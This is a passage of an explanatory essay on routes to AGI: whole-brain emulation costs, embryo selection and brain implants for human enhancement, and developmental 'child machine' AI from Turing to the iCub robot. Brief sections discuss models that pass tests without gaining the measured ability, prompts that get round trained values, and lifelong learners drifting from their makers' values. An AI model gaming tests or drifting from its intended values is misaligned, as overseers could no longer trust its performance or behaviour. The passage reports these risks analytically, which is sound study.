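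Three recent techniques could lower this cost. Expansion microscopy soaks the tissue in a polymer that expands it as much as twentyfold, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins to make neighbours easier to tell apart. Google's PATHFINDER software checks whether a traced neuron has a plausible shape, and Schons credits it with reducing human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7–21 billion would fall to roughly $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

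| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Price per neuron for a $1 billion connectome | About $10 | About $0.01 |
| Expected cost of the first connectome | Low hundreds of millions of dollars | About $100 billion |
| Storage for the images | 1 exabyte (10^18 bytes) | 2–2.8 zettabytes (10^21 bytes) |
| Memory to run the model | 1–2 terabytes | 1–3 petabytes |
| Computation to run it in real time | 10^14 to 10^16 FLOPS | About 10^19 FLOPS |
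| Schons's optimistic forecast for an emulation | About $1 billion, 2030s | Tens of billions of dollars, late 2040s |

A human connectome at $100 billion would cost a little over $1 per neuron, a hundred times what a $1 billion budget allows. The connectome alone would also cost more than Schons forecasts for the entire human emulation, so his forecast depends on prices continuing to fall. He allows for ten times the cost, another ten years for the mouse, and another 20 to 50 years for a human. He expects a good emulation of a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years, for about $100 million.

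The computation figures are rough too. For a mouse, the 2025 report gives about 10^14 FLOPS and Schons's essay gives 50 to 100 times more, although both use simple neuron models. Even the high figures are far below the 10^37 FLOPS that Shulman and Bostrom estimated for rerunning evolution in a year. The difficulty is storing and moving the data. A large AI chip can perform 10^14 operations a second but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the data for a mouse brain would fill the memory of four to seven chips. Schons suggests about 20 chips for a mouse and 20,000 for a human.

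In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a network of 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 chips. It ran at 1/120 of natural speed, mainly because the chips had to wait for one another's messages. The team estimated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The experiment shows that existing machines can run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, but the network did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

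### Copying without a theory

Whole-brain emulation appeals mainly because it seems to require no theory of intelligence. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares it to running an old Nintendo game on a laptop. The emulator reproduces the console's logic, so the game behaves as it always did, even in parts that the emulator's programmers have never played. Similarly, a model that got every neuron and synapse right would reason as the original brain did, even if no one understood how reasoning works.

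But programmers know what a console's circuits do, while neuroscientists don't know which details of a brain they can leave out. Readers of the critique argued about how much this matters. One pointed out that engineers can delete or round off many of an artificial network's weights without ruining it, and expected brains, which have to work with noisy parts, to be at least as robust. Another replied that random errors tend to cancel out, but a missing chemical pathway would push the entire brain in one direction, as a minute dose of LSD does. The first reader answered that an error that large would show up even in a few neurons in a dish. This seems right for effects that appear within seconds, but a mistake in how synapses change over weeks would be much harder to catch.

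### Whether emulation would help or harm

Some people want emulation for safety reasons. A copied person would presumably keep a person's values, while engineers have to instil values in an artificial system and may fail. But people's values differ, and someone who could run at high speed and make copies of himself would be dangerous if his values were bad. The first human emulation also probably won't be a copy of any particular person. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, because no single brain will supply enough. If they use machine learning to fill the gaps, they will be rewarding the model for giving the right outputs, which makes it more like a simulation. The more they rely on such training, the less reason there is to expect the model to have human values.

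Some writers on AI risk go further and argue that research on emulation does more harm than good. A complete emulation needs many components, and researchers will understand some of them years before the rest. An incomplete set won't produce a person, but it might show engineers how brains learn from so little experience. AI companies could then use that method in systems without human values. On this view, the research adds to the danger at every stage until it fully succeeds, and most ambitious projects never get that far. The Allen Institute lists the result these critics fear, AI that learns more efficiently, among the benefits of emulation research.

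The argument is weaker for wiring maps than for studies of how synapses change, which are a more plausible source of ideas for AI. Researchers have had the worm's connectome for forty years, but it hasn't shown them how the worm learns, so a wiring map alone probably reveals little. Even the synapse studies may not speed up the scaling route much, since it has advanced quickly without relying on new neuroscience.

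Timing is the more serious objection to emulation as a route to AGI. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is more than twenty years away, while the length of tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling every few months. He began working on emulation mainly because he hoped it would make AI safer, and he says the speed of AI development has made him less certain of that reason. AI can speed up neuron tracing, but he doubts it will shorten the whole process by much, because preparing tissue and running experiments on living animals take time. If AGI comes first, emulation will be too late to make it safer, and unfinished emulations will have had little time to make it more dangerous.

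## Augmenting human intelligence first

Augmenting human intelligence could help with AGI much earlier than emulation, which helps only once researchers can copy a mind well enough to run it. Even a small gain in researchers' intelligence may improve their research. Supporters expect smarter people to design AGI sooner or more safely, and some add that a person closely joined to a computer might count as a new kind of general intelligence.

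In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that enhancing people first was perhaps the most attractive path, and suggested combining genetic engineering with better institutions. He didn't think enhanced people could keep up with machines, because computers can eventually process far more information than any brain. He expected enhanced people to make faster progress in computer science and so build those machines sooner. He thought the earlier arrival was probably worth it if more competent people then managed the transition.

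### Is a person with AI agents an AGI?

Suppose a programmer spends her day directing AI agents. In the morning, they write and test code while she rejects the bad versions. In the afternoon, they summarize a contract and draft a reply for her to correct. She and the agents together do far more work, and more kinds of work, than she could alone.

A person and her AI agents together have general intelligence, but she already had it without them. An AGI has to be a machine, so whether the agents are one depends on whether they can handle the full range of her work without her. If they can't, she is supplying the part they lack. An implant that let her direct the agents by thought would not change this.

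The programmer and her agents can fairly be treated as a single thinker, since people have always thought with tools and the line between a person and her notebook is arguably arbitrary, but that thinker is an enhanced human. In the comments on *SRG 4*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's chapter, one reader claimed that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. Another answered that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. If so, such a team gets smarter mainly through progress on the scaling route.

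### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In IVF, doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of tiny genetic effects to predict a trait. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. On average, compared with a random choice, they gain

expected gain = expected best of n draws × spread of the predictor among siblings

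The first factor depends only on the number of embryos. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The second factor is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos.

*Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated the effects of selecting embryos for intelligence. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, the estimate assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos. Choosing the best of ten would then give a gain of 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points, which the post compares to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. This required a much better predictor than anyone had in 2014. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next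 50 years.

| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain with a spread of 7.5 points | Gain with 3.97 points | Gain with 2.35 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.9 | 7.6 |

The two smaller spreads come from figures in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Siblings differ by only about half of the genetic variance found in the whole population. If a predictor explains a share R² of the variation in IQ, its spread among siblings is therefore

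15 × √(R² / 2)

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ in the population. A large study of siblings suggests that the best possible predictor of this type would explain 14%, which gives a spread of 3.97 points and a gain of about 6 points from ten embryos. The scores available when the article appeared explained 4.9%, which works out at 3.6 points.

### What the companies sell

At least two American companies, Nucleus and Herasight, test embryos for intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that selecting an embryo with Herasight's predictor is supposed to raise IQ by 6 to 9 points. If that range assumes a choice among ten embryos, a 9-point gain would require a predictor that explains about 30% of the variation in IQ, twice the maximum given in The Infinitesimal.

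The ceiling is open to dispute. Short intelligence tests give noisy results, and the noise hides part of the genetic influence. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis based on data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that common genetic variants explain over 33% of the variation in existing test scores and would explain over 44% with better tests. But the estimate came from comparing unrelated people, and those with similar DNA often also live in the same region and have similar incomes. Martschenko and Trejo (2026), in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, point out that polygenic scores pick up some of these social differences. Those differences don't help in choosing between siblings, who will grow up in the same home. Emily Merchant of UC Davis notes that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variation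 among unrelated white Americans but about 5% among siblings. It explains almost none among people of colour.

Real IVF patients would gain less than the formula predicts. They typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. When *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses in two groups of patients, the gain from the best predictor of 2016 fell from about 3 IQ points with ten embryos to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other. Researchers at the University of Melbourne call the predictions extremely uncertain and put the benefit at perhaps a few IQ points. The medical geneticist Susan Klugman told Michigan Public (2026) that parents who choose an embryo for one trait might unknowingly also choose a disease.

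Even a real gain of six points would be hard to notice in one child, since a person's score typically changes by about eight points when they retake a test a month later. Across a population it would matter more. IQ scores rose by about six points every two decades for much of the twentieth century, for reasons researchers still debate. If everyone's IQ rose by six points and the spread stayed the same, about five times as many people would score above 160. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* doubts that more than a tenth of Americans would ever use IVF for this purpose. If a tenth did, the number of people above 160 would rise by only about 40%.

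### Repeated selection and gene editing

In the table, going from ten embryos to a thousand only doubles the gain, so larger batches don't solve the problem. Iterated embryo selection would get around this by breeding several generations in the laboratory. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Each round would start from the improved embryos of the last, so the gains would add up. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that a round would take six months or less.

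In theory, iterated embryo selection could raise a trait by several standard deviations. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. The laboratory would also need many unrelated donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* included a guess that the method was more than ten years away and would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Forecasts of this kind are very rough, and *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* labels its own summary a table of made-up numbers.

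Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it doesn't depend on having many embryos. But it requires knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence, whereas embryo selection only requires knowing which variants predict them. A harmless marker can predict a difference because it often sits next to the causal variant and children inherit the two together, but editing only the marker has no effect. Thousands of variants influence intelligence, so even the right edit adds very little, and each extra edit risks damaging the DNA elsewhere. Current methods can make only a few edits safely.

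### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface uses electrodes to record from neurons or to stimulate them. Most people who use implants to communicate have lost speech or movement. In 2023 a team at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024 the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, a man with paralysis below the shoulders, controlled a cursor at about 8 bits per second, roughly equivalent to picking the correct target out of 256 every second. Such devices restore much of what their users had lost, but healthy people talk at about 150 words a minute, so even an implant twice as fast as the one from 2023 would be slower than their speech.

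Bostrom doubted that implants would produce superintelligence. In the summary in *SRG 4*, he objects that surgery is risky and that implants would struggle to move information better than our eyes, ears and hands already do. He also thought that the brain's main bottlenecks probably lie elsewhere, since you can download a textbook in seconds but need months to understand it. An implant also couldn't simply copy knowledge from one person's brain to another's, because each brain represents concepts in its own way.

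Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, has argued that the real constraint is output, because people type with their thumbs far more slowly than they think. He wants a faster connection to computers so that people can keep pace with AI. This would help someone who already knows what to say. But the programmer with her agents spends much of the day reading code and deciding whether it is right, and an implant that transmitted her instructions faster wouldn't speed that up.

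An implant that improved understanding or memory would have to write useful information into the brain. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* describes an artificial retina as the most advanced device that both reads and writes. The retina's designers know that its input is light, and they can model much of how a natural retina processes it. For learning and memory, scientists don't fully understand even the inputs. According to the review, the necessary theory exists for only a few brain areas, and engineers still can't implant electrodes safely enough.

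### Groups of people and machines

Groups can become more intelligent without any change to their members. *SRG 4* mentions writing, printing, currency and better-run businesses as past examples, and Bostrom considered the internet a possible future superintelligence. The modern version of this path is to form teams of people and AI systems.

The evidence that teams of people and AI outperform both people alone and AI alone is mixed. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI. They tended to do well at creating things and badly at making decisions. They also did well when the person was better than the AI, and badly when the AI was better, perhaps because people overruled correct answers. Similarly, in chess, a player with a computer could beat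 the best computers for some years after Deep Blue's victory, until the programs became so strong that human advice made them worse.

In AI research, humans and AI working together still do better than either does alone. Assistants appear to speed up Anthropic's researchers, while OpenAI's agents often fail when they work alone. If the pattern in the experiments holds, the human contribution will shrink as the agents improve.

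### How long each method takes

Better tools and organizations help at once, and an implant could help an adult within months of surgery if anyone knew how to build a useful one. Genetic methods help only after the children grow up. The first child selected by polygenic score was born in mid-2020 and will turn 25, a typical age for starting a research career, in 2045. An embryo selected at the end of 2026 would reach that age in 2052. If iterated selection became possible in ten years, the first people born through it would start research careers in the 2060s.

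The genetic methods would remain far behind the scaling route even if scaling progress slowed greatly. They could affect how people build AGI only if progress in AI stalls for decades or governments stop it.

### The case for enhancing people while slowing AI

Some people who fear that AGI would kill everyone want governments to do that. The best-known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hopes a delay would give much smarter people time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might notice and correct for their own biases, and might stop expecting a clever idea to work when it won't. This would be valuable if the first serious mistake with AGI leaves no chance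 to try again.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), a blogger who works on human enhancement, gives a longer defence. One objection is that some of the extra geniuses would build AGI. tsvibt replies that extra intelligence would help careful builders more than careless ones. A careless builder can keep trying, since each failed attempt leaves everyone alive, while a builder of safe AGI may have to succeed the first time. tsvibt also expects smarter laboratory leaders to see the danger more clearly, and a world with many human geniuses to have less need of artificial ones.

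I would expect clearer sight of the danger to help less than this suggests.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic took the risk seriously before they started the companies, and many of them gave it as a reason for building the technology themselves. tsvibt also offers a more general argument, the reversal test. Making people less intelligent surely wouldn't reduce the risk, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so raising it should help. But anyone who thinks talented researchers are the source of the danger will reject the first premise, because a world with fewer of them would probably reach AGI later.

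Bostrom and tsvibt both favour enhancement but expect opposite effects on when AGI arrives. Bostrom accepts an earlier arrival because he expects enhanced people to manage it better, whereas tsvibt hopes that smarter people would choose not to build it. Nobody has evidence about how a generation of enhanced researchers would behave.

The plan also needs far larger gains than embryo selection can deliver today. Six IQ points would not make an average researcher as capable as von Neumann, so the plan depends on iterated selection or something equally powerful. It also requires a pause of perhaps 35 years, because the first children selected during a ten-year pause would still be in primary school when it ended. tsvibt concedes that no one knows how to persuade nearly everyone not to build AGI for a century.

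## What makes an approach developmental

Genetic enhancement would be slow mainly because the children have to grow up. On the developmental route, researchers bring up a machine instead. They would still have to wait for it to learn, but only once, because they could then copy the trained machine.

### Turing's child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, came to the idea by working out how long it would take to program an adult mind by hand. He guessed that a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation would need about a billion binary digits of storage, half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Sixty people working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day might finish in fifty years if they never had to throw anything away, and he thought there ought to be a faster way.

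Turing reasoned that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. A programmer could reproduce only the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If that was right, the program could be short. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

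Turing didn't expect the first child machine to be any good. The experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would go faster than evolution, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Computer scientists now call this bilevel optimization. An outer search looks for a good starting state and learning rule, and tests each candidate by letting it learn from beginning to end. If one upbringing takes a month of computing, comparing a hundred designs takes a hundred months.

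Turing considered teaching the machine by reward and punishment, an early form of reinforcement learning. Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes an earlier design of Turing's that started with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled its tentative instructions and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. It learned very slowly, and Turing found the experiment disappointing.

One problem with teaching by reward and punishment is that each conveys only a yes or a no. Picking one word from a vocabulary of about a thousand takes ten such answers, so a pupil who had to discover a 200-word poem this way would need 2,000. Turing therefore wanted another channel, a symbolic language in which the teacher could give orders. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey the language, and would need far fewer of them after that.

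He expected the teacher to know very little about what was going on inside the pupil, just as people who train neural networks today know little about what goes on inside them. He thought the machine could manage without legs or eyes, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind but got an education because she and her teacher could communicate. He was less sure where to begin, since some people favoured an abstract activity such as chess, while others wanted to buy the machine the best possible sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child. He thought researchers should try both.

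### Five features

Later researchers have defined the approach in several ways. Weng, McClelland and colleagues (2001), in *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, required a machine with a body and a program that isn't written for any particular task, since the programmer can't know what the machine's future owners will teach it. A textbook definition that Johnston (2023) quotes in *The Construction of Reality in an AI* covers robots and other artificial agents whose design takes direct inspiration from the way children develop. IEEE's *Autonomous Mental Development* emphasizes abilities that grow step by step, guided by the learner's own motivation and by feedback from its surroundings. These definitions and Turing's proposal have enough in common to give five features:

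1. The system starts with little knowledge and isn't built for one task.
2. It chooses much of its own experience.
3. Its abilities are cumulative, so that later ones depend on earlier ones.
4. It has a body, or some other way to act on its surroundings and see what happens.
5. People or other agents teach it, and adjust their teaching to what it can already do.

Starting with limited abilities may help the learner as well as save the programmer work. Newborn babies see poorly, and *Developmental robotics* (Lungarella, Metta and colleagues, 2003) describes a theory that this protects them from more information than they could handle. A machine that chooses its own experience also needs a reason to try one thing rather than another. Researchers often supply this through intrinsic motivation, a reward the learner generates itself, for example when it meets something new or gets better at predicting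 what will happen. An infant who keeps dropping a spoon from a high chair seems to have a similar motivation.

Cumulative learning is easiest to see in movement. Lungarella and colleagues point out that an infant can't reach for things well until it can control its gaze and head and keep its trunk steady. The infant wasn't practicing for reaching in particular when it learned those skills.

### Ideas that are easy to confuse with it

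Curriculum learning means choosing the order of the training examples, usually from easy to hard. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) describes an experiment that ordered transcripts of conversations with children by the child's age, then in reverse, and then at random. In every version, the experimenters choose the training text and the network has no way to select anything else. The same is true of pretraining, which usually doesn't put the text in any deliberate order.

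Continual learning is necessary for development but not sufficient. A spam filter that updates itself every night keeps learning, but it never becomes able to do anything except filter spam. Embodied AI, meaning AI with a body, doesn't necessarily develop either. Engineers can train a four-legged robot to walk in a simulator, then freeze its weights so that it stops learning, and sell it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" around 2000 for a simple AI that improves its own design, so that each version is better at designing the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a modest example. Seed AI sounds closest to a child machine, but a child becomes much more capable without redesigning its brain, by applying roughly the same means of learning to more and more material. The difference isn't absolute, because Turing also hoped for what he called a snowball effect, in which the machine would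 get better at learning as it learned (quoted by Proudfoot). But he expected most of the improvement to come from education.

### Three hard cases

Many real systems have some of the five features.

| | Language model tuned by human feedback | Game player that learns by self-play | Robot trained on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited start | Yes, random weights | Mostly, though engineers build in the rules of the game | Often not, since many start from a pretrained model |
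| Chooses its experience | Very little | Partly, through its own moves | No |
| Cumulative abilities | Partly, since tuning builds on pretraining | Yes, its opponent improves as it does | Rarely |
| Acts and sees results | Only after pretraining | Yes, within the game | Not while learning from recordings |
| Social teaching | Ratings of its answers | None | People show it what to do, but seldom adjust to its progress |

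The language model begins with weights at least as blank as Turing's notebook and learns from a huge quantity of text that other people chose to write. In the usual form of human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and each comparison conveys at most one yes or no. This is very close to the channel that Turing found too narrow. The feedback works because pretraining has already given the model most of its abilities. The model is therefore on the scaling route, even though people have corrected it many times.

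Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 complicates this verdict, because Astra explored unfamiliar games and worked out the rules for itself. But its weights stayed the same throughout, so unless it keeps notes, it starts each game without anything it learned from the last one.

A self-play program comes much closer to the definition. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. It developed its abilities through its own activity, and it always had an opponent at about its own level. But its world was too limited to produce general intelligence, because the rules of each game determined what it could do and what counted as success, and nobody could have taught it to do anything else.

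The robot has a body, which makes it look more like a child than the other two. But if a person steers its arms through folding several hundred shirts and a network learns to reproduce the movements, the robot has learned from recordings, much as a language model learns from text. It would be more developmental if it practised by itself, identified sleeves as a weakness, worked on them and asked for help when it got stuck.

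A better way to classify a system is therefore to ask what it would lose if it had never acted and nobody had responded to it, rather than to count its features. A robot trained on demonstrations would lose nothing. A language model would lose some of its skill and most of its politeness, and AlphaZero would lose everything it had learned.

### What should the notebook contain at the start?

Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. He wrote that one could make it as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logic. Psychologists have long argued about what human children start with, and their answers would lead engineers to build quite different machines.

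The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children construct their knowledge by acting. In his theory, which Johnston summarizes, a newborn's few reflexes are its first schemas, or repeatable patterns of action. An infant who can grasp a finger tries the same movement on a rattle, which Piaget called assimilation. A large ball doesn't fit in one hand, so the infant has to change the schema, which he called accommodation. The schemas gradually combine into more elaborate ones. The child passes through four stages, beginning with sensing and moving in the first two years and ending with abstract reasoning from about age 11. Until about 7, children tend to think that a row of coins has more coins after someone spreads it out.

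An engineer who agrees with Piaget should build a machine with a body, a few reflexes, and a general procedure for making and revising schemas. The engineer can leave out the idea of an object, since the machine should form it by handling things. According to Johnston, researchers who work this way generally reject specialized innate mechanisms.

Piaget's timetable has held up less well than his general idea. Lungarella and colleagues cite evidence that development includes sudden spurts and steps backwards, and that perception and movement change at different rates. Infants also seem to understand some things before they could have learned them by handling objects. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards and hid a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen appeared to pass through the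 space the box occupied than when it stopped, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to still be there.

Spelke and others argue from results like this that people have core knowledge from birth or soon after. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) adds that people in very remote cultures share these abilities, and that children's brains already seem to have specialized networks for number, space and other people's minds. This isn't conclusive, because a five-month-old may have learned a lot from five months of looking at things. Weng and colleagues also describe an experiment that shows how much the brain's organization can depend on experience. When experimenters connected young ferrets' optic nerves to the pathway for hearing, the auditory cortex organized itself much as visual cortex does, and the ferrets learned to use it for seeing.

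For an engineer, the difference between innate and very early knowledge is mostly a difference in what has to be built. If core knowledge is innate, someone has to design representations of objects and agents, or search for them. If infants learn it in their first months, a general learner might acquire it from the right early experience.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, an advocate of NeuroAI, starts from the genomic bottleneck, his term for the mismatch between the small genome and the brain's vast number of connections. Specifying where one connection leads means picking one of 86 billion neurons, which takes about 36 bits. A full list of connections would fill about 450 terabytes, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A newborn's brain still isn't blank, because genes can encode rules, such as which types of cell should connect to which. Evolution has tuned those rules so well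 that many animals can do complicated things with almost no practice. The bottleneck may even be useful, since a rule has to work in many situations to be worth the space it takes up.

On this view, engineers should build in a short set of rules that grows a network with strong biases, rather than a blank network or a long list of facts. Nobody knows what the rules are. Finding them would probably take a search like the one Turing described, in which each candidate set of rules needs a whole upbringing.

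These positions may be easier to reconcile than the debate suggests. A few compact biases might make infants watch moving things and faces, and from this they might learn, by five months, the knowledge that Spelke finds in them. That would fit the results of both the ferret and screen experiments, but it wouldn't tell an engineer which biases to use. Sutton would still advise leaving out ideas about objects and agents. In a 1999 passage that Johnston quotes, Sutton predicted that reinforcement learning research would focus for decades on how a mind builds its own representations. The large laboratories have mostly used reinforcement learning to improve networks that had already learned from text.

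### Growing up instead of scaling up

Luo and colleagues contrast scaling up language models with the way children grow up. A child learns that hidden objects still exist years before studying mechanics, and the later knowledge builds on the earlier. A language model encounters both in the same body of text. Luo and colleagues argue that this difference explains why models can fail when a small detail of a problem changes, and why they sometimes get easy things wrong while doing well on much harder ones.

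In one set of tests that the paper cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, came close to human performance at judging intentions, which children learn to do at six or seven. It failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which many three-year-olds can do. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones.

The proposed remedy is to train models on huge numbers of simulated psychology experiments. In Piaget's three-mountain task, for instance, a child looks at a model landscape and picks the photograph that shows what a doll on the other side would see. A physics simulator could produce endless versions with different mountains, dolls and viewpoints. An obvious danger is that the model would learn to pass the tests without gaining the ability they are supposed to measure.

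The evidence for the diagnosis is also out of date. ARC-AGI-3 depends on core knowledge, and Astra did extremely well on it when it could keep its reasoning. The benchmark's flat grids don't test whether a model can imagine a scene from another angle, so that weakness may remain, but the general claim that scaling can't supply core knowledge now seems doubtful. Even if the remedy worked, the model would choose none of its own experience, so the proposal is closer to pretraining on better-chosen data than to bringing up a child machine.

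### Raising models to have values

Other recent work borrows the idea of upbringing to give models good values. Developers usually train for ability first and try to instil values afterwards. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) compares values added this way to lipstick on a pig, because users can often get round them with a clever prompt. It proposes that models learn values from the first token of pretraining.

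To do this, they would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single narrator. The network would read an account by an "I" who is reading *Moby-Dick* today, rather than the bare text of the book. Facts about forestry might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about taking care of the woods. Simple definitions of honesty would come early, and ethical dilemmas in medicine or law much later. There is far too much text for people to rewrite, so an existing language model would do it. They hope that a model that learns its facts and values together will be hard to separate from its values later.

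Aydin and colleagues offer this as a suggestion and report no experiments, and it may not work as they hope. Whatever sentence introduces *Moby-Dick*, the network still has to learn how Captain Ahab talks in order to predict the text, so it may learn to play other characters as easily as present models do. The values would also come from a teacher model whose values they consider superficial. They reply that the teacher will behave well as long as nobody is trying to mislead it. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the student will hold the same values more firmly than the teacher does.

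*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) proposes a related idea called developmental value learning. An agent would learn values in stages, each suited to what it could understand and do at the time, as a child learns not to throw tantrums long before facing an adult's choices. Minai compares the current method to civilizing an adult who grew up among wolves. He accepts that even deeply learned values can fail under stress or bad influence, as they do in people. He also warns that an agent that learns all its life could gradually lose the values its makers gave it. This is a serious difficulty for the developmental approach, which requires lifelong learning.

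It is also unclear how anyone would know whether the upbringing had succeeded. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) proposes adding explicit rules that a program can check during training and whenever the system chooses an action. Each rule has a priority. If an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth breaks the rule against endangering a life (priority 100), while lying breaks the rule about truthfulness (priority 50), so the program ranks lying above telling the truth without needing a special exception for attackers.

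The checking program relies on a description from another source of whether an action endangers a life or manipulates a person. Writing that description is most of the problem in a real conversation. If the description is wrong, the program can approve a harmful action without any error in its logic, as Drechsler and Plump acknowledge.

Model raising also depends on more control than any parent has, since the student in Aydin and colleagues' plan reads only what its teacher has written for it. A machine with all five developmental features would choose much of its own experience and learn from whomever it met, so its makers would have much less say in the values it picked up.

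## How machines have been made to learn developmentally

For almost forty years, hardly anyone tried to build Turing's child machine. In the late 1980s Gary Drescher, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program that learned about a tiny simulated world in roughly the way Piaget thought infants learn about the real one. Later researchers built robots, gave them teachers, and let some of them choose what to practise. Each learned a few of the things an infant learns and then got no further.

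### Drescher's simulated baby

Drescher's simulated baby had a hand, an eye and a mouth, and occupied a seven-by-seven grid. According to *Learning like a baby*, a survey of the field (Guerin, 2011), the program stored knowledge as schemas with three parts: a context, an action and a result. For example, it learned that if its hand was in front of its mouth (context) and it moved the hand backwards (action), the hand would touch the mouth (result).

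A new schema began as an action alone. The program noted what tended to follow the action and added that as the result. It then looked for conditions that made the prediction more reliable. For example, a schema predicting that moving the hand backwards brings it to the mouth may be right only once in fifty tries, but it becomes dependable once the context includes the hand's position. After exploring for a while, the program could predict the effects of most of its actions.

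The grid also contained objects that sometimes moved by themselves, so a grab that had just worked might fail the next time. Drescher let the program create a new variable, which he called a synthetic item. It switched on when a grab succeeded and off when one failed, so it was usually on when an object was there. The program had no direct input for whether an object was present, but it had built something close to that idea from its own experience, much as Piaget said infants do.

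The method was too slow for a larger world, because the program checked every schema at every step and kept all the half-finished ones. In 2004 Harold Chaput reproduced Drescher's results with a program in which schemas competed for a fixed amount of space. He also used the method in a robot that collected balls. The robot had five visual sensors, each of which detected only whether something was in its part of the view. After the robot turned towards a ball, the ball was often still slightly off-centre and would drift to one side as the robot approached. The robot therefore learned to turn twice before setting off instead of correcting its course on the way. But its world held only identical balls on a flat floor, so there was little else to discover.

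### Cog, SAIL and iCub

Brooks thought that simulated worlds let researchers leave out the hard parts of a problem without noticing. In 1993 he and his students at MIT began to build Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and two arms. Cog learned to point at things. It first learned how far to turn its eyes to look directly at an object. Then it stretched out an arm, saw where its hand ended up, and used the distance between hand and target to correct the next attempt. Because it could already aim its eyes, nobody had to tell it how far the arm had missed.

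Cog later learned about objects by poking them. It treated parts that moved together as one object, and after enough pokes it could predict that a toy car would roll along its length and a bottle sideways. When the project ended in 2003, Cog had a collection of such skills, but different students had developed them largely separately, and together they didn't produce a robot that kept learning new things.

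Juyang Weng, who led the 2001 paper calling for autonomous mental development, built a robot named SAIL at Michigan State University. A teacher pushed SAIL along a corridor to show it how to drive there. The robot stored each view with the movement the teacher had made it perform, and repeated that movement when it later met a similar view. The same program also learned to respond to spoken commands. Weng's main point was that nobody had written it for either task. But SAIL relied on a person to demonstrate nearly every new action, and it never got far beyond corridors and simple commands.

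In 2004, a European consortium started work on iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a three- or four-year-old. It has 53 joints that move independently, and its designers published the plans so that laboratories could all use the same robot. In one experiment, an iCub learned the names of objects by linking each object to the posture in which it had looked at it. When an experimenter said a new name while pointing to an empty spot, the robot attached the name to the object it had previously seen there. Changing the robot's posture between seeing the object and hearing the name disrupted this, as it did with 16-month-old infants.

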